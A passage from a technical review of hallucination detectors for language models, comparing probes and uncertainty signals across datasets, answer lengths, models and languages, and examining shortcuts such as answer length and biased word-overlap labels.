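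Chauhan and colleagues used the test labels to choose the best single signal, which made the comparison harder for the ensembles. But they also reported the best of four kinds of ensemble separately for each condition, which favours the ensembles. Every transfer stayed within one domain, so their settings are closer to a move from TriviaQA to Natural Questions than to ProbeDrift's move from summaries to science questions. They did not train on mathematics and test on factual questions, and they warn that the loss could be substantially larger there.

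Ensembles should still transfer better than probes, because agreement among samples means roughly the same thing in any dataset, and a classifier with 17 inputs has far less room to learn the peculiarities of its training data than one with thousands of activations. Combining several kinds of signal also protects against the failure of one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best signal based only on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.74 on one factual set, HotpotQA, but 0.54 on the other, SimpleQA. The ensemble trained on HotpotQA still did at least as well on SimpleQA as the best single signal, which for this model was based on agreement among samples and had an AUROC of 0.85.

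## Detectors that learn features of the dataset

A probe with thousands of inputs can learn any difference between the right and wrong answers in its training data, whether or not the difference is related to truth. If the wrong answers in one question set are longer, or come from a different source, a probe can score well on that set by detecting length or source alone. It will fail on a set where that difference is missing or reversed.

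### Cues in the answers and the questions

Hallucinated and faithful answers can differ greatly in length. Across the 15,443 pairs of answers to financial questions in *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. Flagging long answers would work well on that set but may not work on other questions. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, response length predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.78 overall but 0.45 on narrow questions with short answers.

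Some benchmarks use wrong answers that the tested model didn't produce. HaluEval, for example, pairs right answers with false ones that ChatGPT generated. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval for a baseline that used only the wording of the answers. The paper's own probe, which reads the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, scored 0.96 on the supplied answers but 0.62 when the model answered freely. The wording of the supplied answers probably explains much of the 0.96, although a model's own mistakes may also be harder to detect.

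A detector can also use the question alone to predict whether the answer will be correct. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer a question correctly. The encoder received only the question. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, it achieved an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for a probe on Llama's activations. Llama got most questions right in some subjects and most wrong in others, so recognising the subject was enough for a good score.

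When Seo and colleagues trained on some subjects and tested on others, the encoder's score fell to 0.58 and the probe's to 0.70. The probe still scored about 0.13 higher, which suggests that it had also learned something about Llama's own knowledge. A much simpler signal did slightly better than the probe on the new subjects. The researchers told Llama to answer in one word and used the probabilities of its most likely first tokens, which scored 0.69 on the original split and 0.73 on the new one.

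### Task type in RAGTruth

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) reports a similar shortcut in RAGTruth, a widely used set of model responses based on supplied text, where human annotators marked which responses contained hallucinations. The responses come from three tasks: answering questions from passages, summarising news, and describing a business from JSON data. For Llama-2-7B, 86% of the business descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

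A classifier that flags every business description and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71 on the test set. ReDeEP, a leading detector that compares the model's use of the supplied text with its use of stored knowledge, scored 0.73 or 0.75, depending on the version.

The naive classifier's score follows from the error rates alone. In the test set, about 82% of the business descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 35% of the answers and 34% of the summaries (these shares follow from the precision of detectors that flagged everything). With 100 responses of each kind, the classifier flags 82 of 151 hallucinated responses and 18 of 149 faithful ones. A yes-or-no detector's AUROC is halfway between its hit rate and one minus its false-alarm rate:

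$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{0.54+(1-0.12)}{2}=0.71$$

A linear probe on the last layer of Llama-2-7B identified the JSON task perfectly, so a detector that reads activations can easily learn the same rule. Dubanowska and colleagues measured each task separately to remove this shortcut. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-2-7B.

| Detector | Business descriptions | Question answering | Summaries | All tasks together |
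|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| SAPLMA | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Every detector did better on the combined set than on any single task, because many of the combined pairs consist of a hallucinated business description and a faithful response from another task. ReDeEP ranked the business descriptions worse than chance. The plain linear probe scored highest throughout, though the researchers report results from its best layer, which favours it. With Llama-3-8B, it reached 0.88 on question answering but was near chance on the other two tasks, so no method was consistently best.

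All the methods were close to random out of domain. When trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, another set of questions about supplied passages, the linear probe scored 0.51, ReDeEP 0.52 and SAPLMA 0.55. A linear probe trained on SQuAD scored 0.69 on SQuAD and 0.45 on RAGTruth.

Some of this loss may come from the classifiers' thresholds rather than from how they rank responses. Several classifiers in the transfer tests flagged every response and have an AUROC of exactly 0.5000, which suggests that the researchers computed those values from yes-or-no decisions. The labeling method also changed, from human annotators for the RAGTruth responses to a larger Llama model that graded the SQuAD answers against reference answers.

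### Labels that penalise long answers

Researchers often grade answers automatically by their word overlap with a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. If that sequence has $\ell$ words, the answer $m$ and the reference $n$, the score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

Suppose the reference is "Paris" and answers scoring below 0.3 count as wrong. The answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2/7, or about 0.29, and counts as wrong. With a one-word reference, every answer of six or more words counts as wrong, even if it is accurate.

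Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, compared these labels with grades from GPT-4o-mini. For Mistral-7B on the open version of Natural Questions, the choice of label changed which signal looked best:

| Signal | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Eigenscore | 0.87 | 0.67 |

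Eigenscore measures how much activations vary among sampled answers, and for Mistral its correlation with answer length was 0.89. The effect was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, where average scores for perplexity and semantic entropy hardly changed. Three people also graded 200 of Mistral's answers, chosen to include many on which the two kinds of label disagreed. Agreement with these human grades was 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for ROUGE-L.

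Not all labelling errors distort a comparison in this way. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, distinguish errors that are independent of the uncertainty signal from errors that correlate with it. Suppose a fraction $a$ of the answers labelled right are really wrong and a fraction $b$ of those labelled wrong are really right. If these errors have nothing to do with the signal, the measured AUROC is

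$$\tfrac12+(1-a-b)\left(\mathrm{AUROC}-\tfrac12\right)$$

With 10% errors of each kind, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Every signal loses the same proportion of its advantage over chance, so their ranking stays the same.

Grading errors that correlate with a signal can make a useless signal look good. A model might give 100 right and 100 wrong answers, with half of each group long, so that length doesn't predict correctness. If the grader marks every long answer wrong and grades the short ones correctly, it counts only 50 answers as right, all of them short. Of the 150 it counts as wrong, 100 are long, so length has a measured AUROC of 0.83 for detecting wrong answers.

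Santilli and colleagues saw this effect when they tested eight signals on four question sets and four models, using seven kinds of label. Answer length alone looked competitive under many word-overlap labels but came last under labels from a language-model judge. The bias also favours the plain product of token probabilities, which shrinks as an answer grows. They recommend language-model judges, but warn that a judge can share other biases with a signal, especially if the same model provides both.

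Even with accurate labels, answer length can help predict correctness to some extent. Janiak and colleagues, using GPT-4o-mini's grades, found that the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests whether a signal merely follows length by measuring their correlation after controlling for correctness. For the paper's own confidence signal with Llama, this control shrank the correlation from −0.16 to −0.02 on PopQA but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on TriviaQA.

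Biased labels harm a probe more than an untrained signal, because the probe learns from them. Stacey and colleagues found that the choice of training labels also affected how well probes performed on other datasets.

### Predicting whether "True" or "False" fits

When wrong answers in the training set are longer than right ones, a detector can learn to rely on length even if the labels are accurate. The training examples have to be balanced so that length doesn't predict correctness. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that some earlier probes seemed to track how likely a reply was, or whether it followed instructions. It also found that training designed to separate these features from truth improved the results.

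Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, apply this idea to a model's own answers. They sample 32 answers to each TriviaQA question and grade them by approximate matching with the reference. Then they add the word "True" or "False" after each answer and train a probe, on the activations at that word, to predict whether the word fits. For the capital of Australia, the four cases are:

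| Answer | Added word | What the probe should predict |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | True | Fits |
| Canberra | False | Does not fit |
| Sydney | True | Does not fit |
| Sydney | False | Fits |

The training data contain equal numbers of the four cases. A probe that uses only the answer gives both Canberra rows the same score, although the added word fits in only one of them. The same is true of the Sydney rows, so the length or wording of an answer can't help the probe on its own. Neither can features of the question or the added word alone, since "True" fits half the time. The probe has to combine the word with something about the answer, ideally the model's own representation of whether the answer is correct.

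Bhandari and colleagues compared this with an ordinary probe trained to predict correctness directly from the last token of the answer. Both were small neural networks trained only on TriviaQA. For HaluEval, the models saw only the questions and wrote their own answers, so the false answers supplied with the benchmark were not used. Each cell gives the AUROC of the ordinary probe, then that of the four-class probe.

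| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.65 / 0.74 | 0.54 / 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.75 / 0.69 | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.64 / 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.62 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.57 |

The ordinary probe does better on TriviaQA for two of the three models but worse in five of the six transfers, as one would expect if it had learned cues specific to TriviaQA. The pattern is clear only for Gemma and Llama, because Qwen's ordinary probe was already much worse on TriviaQA. For Llama, the ordinary probe does worse in transfer by only 0.02 and 0.04.

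A probe can still beat chance on the balanced labels without any information about truth. Suppose 70% of wrong answers are long and 30% of right ones are. A probe that predicts that "True" fits short answers and "False" fits long ones would be right 70% of the time. A linear probe can't build this rule from length and the added word as separate features, because it only adds up their contributions, but a neural network can. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may do something like this.

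The linear results make it less likely that the loophole explains everything. A linear probe trained on the four-class labels also beat the ordinary neural network in five of the six transfers, by 0.01 to 0.05. The probe could have used the length rule only if the language model's layers had already combined length with the added word.

The evidence comes from models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and three sets of short factual questions. The best transfer score, 0.74, is modest for a detector. The two probes were often tested on different numbers of answers, so the smaller differences between them are hard to trust. On PopQA, Llama asked for clarification in 22% of its sampled responses, often because several people shared a name, and the matching program counted these requests as wrong answers. The four-class scheme can't correct these grading errors because its targets come from the same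 grades.

The comparison also changed both the labels and the position at which the probe reads activations. The four-class probe reads them at the added word, and the ordinary probe reads them at the end of the answer. Adding "True" or "False" may itself lead the model to represent correctness more clearly, much as the question "Is the following correct?" improved some transfer in Poulis and colleagues' experiments. Position clearly matters for some models. When the four-class neural probes were applied at the end of TriviaQA answers, Gemma's still scored 0.70, but Llama's and Qwen's did no better than chance. Training an ordinary probe at the added word would show how much of the improvement comes from the labels.

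## From short answers to long texts

Most detectors built on benchmark questions give each short answer a single score. But people often ask a chatbot for several paragraphs, in which most statements may be right and a few wrong. Qwen3-8B's biography of the actress Gemma Arterton, for example, correctly listed *Quantum of Solace* among her films but wrongly added *The Golden Compass*. Moving a detector from benchmark questions to such texts changes the length of the output, how it is labelled and usually its subject.

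### Scoring claims instead of answers

Suppose a text makes 20 independent claims, each with an 85% chance of being right. The chance that the whole text is right is $0.85^{20}$, or about 4%. A detector could label every text as wrong and nearly always be correct, but it would not help a reader find the errors. Grading the whole text on a scale avoids giving nearly every text the same label, but it doesn't locate the errors either. Stacey and colleagues used such grades, and their probes fell from a PRR of about 0.3 to near chance on long answers outside their own data.

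Claim-level scoring treats each statement in a text as a separate answer. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split the text into atomic claims, each with one checkable piece of information. The model also copies the exact words that express each claim and gives their position in the text. A detector can then score the claim from those words, and a second language model labels the claim right or wrong.

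The labelling model needs testing on claims from long texts. Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite agreed with a person on 94% to 98% of short answers, depending on the question set, but it labelled all 104 claims in a sample about books as true. Srey and colleagues therefore used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini to label the claims in long texts.

The share of right claims also varies widely by topic. Across nine domains and three models, it ranged from 33% in one set of biographies written by Qwen3-8B to 95% in Gemma-3-12B's texts about books. If a detector caught 70% of wrong claims and flagged 10% of right ones in both, 93% of its flags would be correct in those biographies but only 25% in the texts about books. Some of the variation may come from the labelling. For the first set of biographies, the judge had reference texts and counted any claim they didn't support as wrong. It had no reference texts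 for the other eight domains, including a second set of biographies, where it marked 67% of Qwen's claims as right.

*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) found that detectors run before the model starts writing are most reliable when answers are short and constrained, and perform worse relative to other methods as answers get longer. Some of the uncertainty can't be resolved without seeing the answer, and a single score for the prompt can't show which claims in a long answer will be wrong.

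### Nineteen features on seven question sets

Before testing long texts, Srey and colleagues measured how much a detector's performance drops when only the question set or the answer format changes. They call their study factorised because it varies one design choice at a time. They computed 19 kinds of feature from the same answers and fitted a linear probe to each.

Of the seven question sets, TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA are short-answer, BoolQ and StrategyQA are yes-or-no, and CommonsenseQA and ARC are multiple-choice. A transfer is "same-task" if both sets have the same format and "cross-task" if they don't. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the features. The in-domain column shows averages over five models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the other two columns are for Qwen3-8B alone.

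| Feature | Size | In-domain | Same task | Cross-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations averaged over tokens and layers | Thousands of numbers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Last-layer activation at the last token | Thousands of numbers | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratio | One number per attention head | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 10 numbers | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
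| Internal variance | 3 numbers | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Covariance determinant | 1 number | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Token entropy | 1 number | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

Raw activations do best in-domain because they carry a lot of information about the question and answer, including the subject and format. Qwen3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and each question set provided only about 800 to 1,000 training answers. With more weights than examples, a linear probe easily picks up cues that don't hold in other domains. A direction that separates right answers from wrong ones at the end of a person's name may not do so at the letter "B" in a multiple-choice answer.

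Internal variance reduces each answer to three numbers. One is token entropy, and another, the covariance determinant, measures how far the layers' activations vary independently of one another. The third is circular variance, which measures how much the activations change direction from layer to layer. With $\bar{\mathbf h}_l$ for the average activation at layer $l$, from 0 to $L$, it is

$$1-\left\lVert\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\frac{\bar{\mathbf h}_l}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf h}_l\rVert}\right\rVert$$

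The value is 0 if every layer points in the same direction, and 0.29 if half the layers point at right angles to the other half. A probe that uses only three such numbers can learn little that is specific to one question set. This limits its in-domain accuracy, but it lost almost no accuracy in transfer.

A small feature can still depend on the format. The lookback ratio measures, for each attention head, how much attention goes to the prompt and how much to the answer written so far. It transferred without loss between sets of the same format but performed near chance across formats. Prompts differ greatly between formats (a BoolQ prompt includes a whole passage), which probably changes the ratio whether or not the answer is right. The ranking of the features also changed substantially with Gemma-3-12B, so internal variance is not a safe choice for every model.

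More flexible probes generally transferred less well, although they improved results for some of the weaker features. Adding text around the answer could hurt performance even when the question set stayed the same. Probes usually ranked answers less well when the model was prompted to write one sentence of reasoning before a multiple-choice answer than when it answered directly. Longer reasoning reversed some of the loss. Srey and colleagues suggest that a single sentence adds stock phrases but little information about correctness.

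### When the training set decides the sign

Srey and colleagues found that probes on a single number, either circular variance or the covariance determinant, sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders when trained on different question sets. A linear probe on one number $f$ computes $\sigma(wf+b)$, so only the sign of $w$ affects how it ranks answers. If a positive $w$ gives an AUROC of 0.70 on some question set, a negative $w$ must give 0.30.

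This explains why the covariance determinant appears to improve in transfer. A probe can learn the wrong sign from its own training sample, while one trained on another set learns the right sign by chance. The average of 0.42 for token entropy across tasks suggests that its sign flipped too. Entropy used without training avoids this problem because the operator decides in advance that higher entropy means a more doubtful answer.

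### Five hundred entities in nine domains

Srey and colleagues then asked three models to write up to 512 tokens about each of 500 people, places, works and events. The entities came from earlier research, mostly from a study of uncertainty heads, which are small trained networks that score claims. Each domain yielded about 540 to 980 claims.

They compared probes trained on about 7,000 answers from the seven benchmarks with probes trained on 256 labelled claims from the first set of biographies. They also tested signals that need no training, including semantic entropy from five samples. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight other domains, with standard errors of about 0.01.

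| Signal | Training data | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer activation | Benchmarks | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Last-layer activation | 256 biography claims | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Ten highest probabilities at every layer | Benchmarks | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Ten highest probabilities at every layer | 256 biography claims | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Internal variance | Benchmarks | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
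| Internal variance | 256 biography claims | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Token entropy | None | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | None | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Srey and colleagues conclude that benchmark-trained probes on compressed features are a practical starting point when an operator has no labels from the new domain. They note that these probes need one generated text, while semantic entropy needs five samples. But token entropy also needs only one text, requires no training, and did as well as internal variance or slightly better on all three models. Since token entropy is one of the three numbers in internal variance, it may account for most of that probe's transfer. The probe on layer-by-layer probabilities did not clearly beat token entropy on any of the models.

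A few labels from the target domain helped much more, but only in that domain. With Qwen3-8B, the probe on last-layer activations reached an AUROC of 0.65 on the first set of biographies after training on 64 claims from that set, 0.72 after 128 and 0.78 after 256. The same kind of probe trained on the benchmarks scored 0.55 there. On the second set of biographies, the probe trained on 256 claims from the first set scored only 0.65, although the prompts were almost identical. The change in labelling between the two sets may explain some of the drop.

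Results also varied by topic. For Qwen, the benchmark-trained probe on internal variance scored 0.78 on films and 0.59 on historical events. Differences of a few hundredths within one topic mean little when few claims are wrong. For example, only about 29 of Gemma's 637 claims about books were wrong, and the standard errors for that topic were around 0.05.

### Entity labels from web search

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from training on long texts. It labels entities, such as names, dates and citations, instead of claims. An entity occupies a definite run of tokens, so a probe can score it before the model finishes the sentence.

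The researchers started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for facts, and wrote about ten times as many new ones, covering medicine, law, science, biography and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the models' responses and labelled it supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. Entities with either of the last two labels count as hallucinated.

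The probe gives each token $i$ a probability $p_i$ of belonging to a hallucinated entity, and the entity's score is the highest of these. Training uses two kinds of error:

$$\mathcal L=(1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_s\mathrm{BCE}\Bigl(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\Bigr)$$

BCE is the binary cross-entropy between a label and a prediction, $s$ runs over the entities, and $w_i$ is 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. If "born in 2002" is wrong, perhaps only the last digits are wrong. The first term still pushes every token's score up, while the second is small as long as one token scores high. The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe first learns from all the tokens and later concentrates on the most informative ones.

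Obeso and colleagues also trained LoRA probes, which add small trainable adjustments to the language model's weights. Because these adjustments can change what the model writes, LoRA probes are not probes in the strict sense. Each cell below gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B, then for Llama-3.3-70B. The training data did not include HealthBench, a set of medical prompts, or MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

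| Test set | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.90 |
| HealthBench | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.98 |
| MATH | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.85 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.88 |

Performance fell far more for untrained signals than for the probes between TriviaQA and long texts. It also fell far more for a simpler method, which asks the model whether its own output contains a hallucination. That method's AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but 0.58 to 0.68 on sentences from long responses.

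A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of them. In a test with 904 errors planted in rephrased Wikipedia text, Claude caught 81% of the errors and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities it extracted as hallucinated. Claude never extracted the errors it missed, and the AUROC covers only extracted entities, so a detector isn't penalized for missing those errors too. But correct entities labeled as hallucinated lower the measured AUROC. If 30% of the extracted entities were really wrong and 16% of the right ones had false labels, a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of about 0.86, assuming the label errors were unrelated to its scores. The probes' results may therefore be close to the highest that such labels allow.

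These scores are still too low for unattended use. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the best probes caught about 70% of the hallucinated entities in long texts. In a response with 40 correct entities and 10 hallucinated ones, such a probe would flag seven of the hallucinated entities and miss three, and it would also flag four correct ones. The researchers also used the probe to stop Llama-3.3-70B from answering short factual questions when the score passed 0.5. Accuracy on the questions the model attempted rose from 28% to 50%, but it attempted only 19% of all questions instead of 76%. The share of all questions it answered correctly therefore fell from 21% to about 10%.

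### Between lengths, subjects and models

Long texts were better training data than short answers. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B linear probes trained only on long texts came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on TriviaQA itself. On long texts, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 AUROC lower than probes trained on long texts. Adding more short answers to the training data narrowed this gap but didn't close it.

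The TriviaQA test was unusually easy because Obeso and colleagues removed borderline cases, keeping only questions that the model had answered right five times out of five or wrong five times out of five. This may have made the loss from long texts to short answers look smaller than it would be on ordinary questions. The two kinds of training example also differed, since a long response contains many labelled entities and a TriviaQA answer only one.

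The transfer to mathematics is more surprising, because the solutions contain no names or dates to check. The researchers scored each solution by its highest token score. A longer solution has more chances of a high score, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so length may have helped the probe. Length is unlikely to explain the whole result, because token entropy, scored the same way, reached only 0.78 and 0.69. Still, the linear probe was no better than semantic entropy for the 8-billion-parameter model.

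Obeso and colleagues also tested whether a detector built on one model works on text from another. They trained a LoRA probe for each of five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, then used each probe to check the other models' responses. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the detector model's own text. Probes on larger models did better on text from all the models, and text from smaller models was easier to check. Each probe stayed attached to the model it was trained on, so this test doesn't show whether a probe's weights would work in a different model.

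A detector that works on another model's text must use something in the text or in the detector model's own knowledge, not only signs of the generating model's uncertainty. It might therefore catch a mistake that the generating model would repeat every time. Srey and colleagues found a similar pattern with lower accuracy. When Qwen3-4B read text written by Qwen3-8B, a benchmark-trained probe on the smaller model's internal variance averaged 0.69 over the eight domains, compared with 0.68 on Qwen3-8B itself. But when Gemma-3-12B read the same text, a probe on the lookback ratio fell to 0.44.

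Training data can also transfer between models. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's annotated responses as when trained on Mistral's own, with differences of at most 0.02. So other researchers can reuse the expensive labels. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) used them to train linear and small neural probes for Qwen2.5-7B.

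### Why the two studies differ

The two studies conflict less than their scores suggest, because Srey and colleagues moved from short answers to long texts, while Obeso and colleagues mostly did the reverse. When Obeso and colleagues tested probes trained on short answers on long texts, AUROC also fell, by about 0.10. That probably leaves an AUROC of about 0.75 for Llama-3.1-8B. With the same model, Srey and colleagues' benchmark-trained probe on last-layer activations averaged only 0.55, so the difference in length doesn't explain the whole gap between the studies.

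Where the probe reads the activations may explain some of the rest. Obeso and colleagues' probes score the tokens of a name or date in both short and long texts, but many of Srey and colleagues' training answers were a letter or a "yes", which have little in common with a claim in the middle of a paragraph.

Obeso and colleagues also trained their main probes on far more varied data, about 25,000 annotated responses from five models. Many of the responses contained dozens of entities. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues had earlier trained probes to find hallucinated passages in three tasks based on supplied information. Those narrowly trained probes transferred poorly between tasks, and from errors that people had edited into the text to errors that models had made.

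HealthBench was an easier test by comparison. Its prompts came from a new source, but the training prompts already covered medicine, and Claude labelled both sets by the same procedure. If Claude tends to mark obscure but real names as unverifiable, a probe that learns to flag obscure names will score well on both. Srey and colleagues' probes did not have this advantage, because their training labels came either from Gemini or from matching the final answer to a reference, while GPT-5.4-Mini labelled the long texts. The mathematics test is better evidence than HealthBench that Obeso and colleagues' probes detect something broader than invented names, because its labels depend only on whether the final answer is right.

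## From one language to another

An operator who tests a detector in English may also need it in Polish or Japanese, where labelled answers are harder to get. There is some reason to expect a probe to still work in another language. Kyriakou and colleagues review studies of multilingual models and find that the layers nearest the input and output are the most specific to one language, while the middle layers represent different languages in overlapping ways. Researchers disagree about whether the middle layers convert everything into something close to English or use representations that belong to no single language. A probe could work across languages in either case, provided that right and wrong answers differ along the same direction in each language.

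### A probe trained only on French

The linear probe of Kyriakou and colleagues, introduced earlier, takes advantage of this overlap. It computes its score from a weighted average of the activations $\mathbf h^{(\ell)}$ of all $L$ layers, and training sets the weights:

$$\alpha_\ell=\frac{e^{w_\ell}}{\sum_{k=1}^{L}e^{w_k}},\qquad \bar{\mathbf h}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\alpha_\ell\,\mathbf h^{(\ell)}$$

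They trained it on graded answers in French and applied it unchanged to five other languages. Choosing French let them test transfer to a close relative, Spanish, and to English, which dominates most models' training data. The questions came from MKQA, which has factual questions that people translated from English, and Global-MMLU, which has academic questions that the researchers converted from multiple choice to free answers.

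The table shows results for Qwen3 8B on MKQA, with the probe reading the last token of the answer. The "own" columns give results for probes trained on the test language, calculated from the gaps Kyriakou and colleagues report.

| Test language | Questions answered correctly | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, own probe | ECE, French probe | ECE, own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
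| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The French probe ranked answers in Spanish and Russian as well as probes trained on those languages did. It did far worse in Japanese, although Qwen's activations clearly contained the information needed to rank the answers, since the Japanese probe had the highest AUROC in the table.

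Linguistic distance explains this only roughly. Russian is further from French than English is, and uses another script, yet the probe did better in Russian than in English. The best training language for Japanese also depended on the model. With Qwen, the probe trained on English scored 0.78 in Japanese and the probe trained on French scored 0.64. With Llama 3.1 8B, the English probe scored 0.64 and the French probe scored 0.77.

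An operator who only needed to rank Qwen's answers could have avoided the transfer problem by using the length-normalised probability of the answer, which needs no training and had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.82 in all six languages. The French probe was more useful with Llama, where it beat this signal in five of the six languages on MKQA but did worse in five of the six on Global-MMLU.

Kyriakou and colleagues also tested which layers mattered. Removing the middle layers made the probe worse, while removing later ones sometimes improved it, probably because the probe had learned something specific to French from them. But a probe that gave every layer the same weight did about as well as the original, so the probe's ability to transfer doesn't depend on the learned layer weights.

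### Ranking follows distance, calibration follows accuracy

Kyriakou and colleagues trained probes on each of the six languages and tested them on all the others. On average, the loss in ranking, measured by AUROC, grew with linguistic distance. The loss in calibration depended more on how much the model's accuracy differed between the two languages. They attribute the first loss to covariate shift, because activations for distant languages are less similar, and the second to prior shift.

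The odds that Qwen's answer was right were about 0.39 times as high in Japanese as in English. If this prior shift were the only change, answers that a well-calibrated English probe rated 50% likely to be right would be right only 28% of the time in Japanese.

Accuracy can't explain every case. Llama answered 27% of the MKQA questions correctly in French and 24% in Spanish, but the French probe's ECE rose from 0.11 in French to 0.54 in Spanish. With so few correct answers, an ECE that high suggests the average Spanish answer got a score of 70% or more. AUROC was still 0.77, so some feature common to Spanish activations had probably raised all the scores. On Global-MMLU, the French probe's ECE for the same model in Spanish was only 0.12. A detector that accepted every answer scored above 50% could therefore have worked reasonably on the Spanish Global-MMLU questions but accepted most of the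 mistakes on Spanish MKQA.

Some of the calibration error comes from the weighting used in training, not from language. Right answers were rarer than wrong ones, so each counted for proportionally more, about 4.6 times as much for Qwen in French. A probe that fits this weighted data perfectly will multiply the true odds of a right answer by 4.6, which turns an 18% chance into 50%. Dividing the odds by the same factor afterwards might improve calibration in every language, but Kyriakou and colleagues leave such corrections to later work.

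The results also depend on the token at which the probe reads the activations. Reading them at the end of the question, before Qwen had written anything, lowered ECE on MKQA in all five new languages (from 0.24 to 0.13 in Polish, for example), but it also lowered AUROC in four of them. The better choice depends on whether the operator needs trustworthy percentages or a good ranking of answers.

### Uncertainty heads trained on English biographies

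A detector that uses attention instead of activations lost less performance when moved between languages. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, trained uncertainty heads on biographies that the models wrote in English. GPT-4o divided the biographies into claims and labelled each claim. Each head is a small transformer, with about 10 million parameters, that estimates whether a claim is wrong. For each token of the claim, it takes as input the language model's attention to the few preceding tokens and the highest next-token probabilities.

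The researchers then tested a head for Gemma 2 9B on biographies in German, Chinese and Russian. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which for a random signal equals the share of wrong claims. That share was 13% in English and 34% in Russian, so the raw scores are hard to compare across languages. The next table rescales them so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | English | German | Chinese | Russian |
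|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty head | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Linear probe on the lookback ratio | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| SAPLMA, on activations | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Best untrained signal | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

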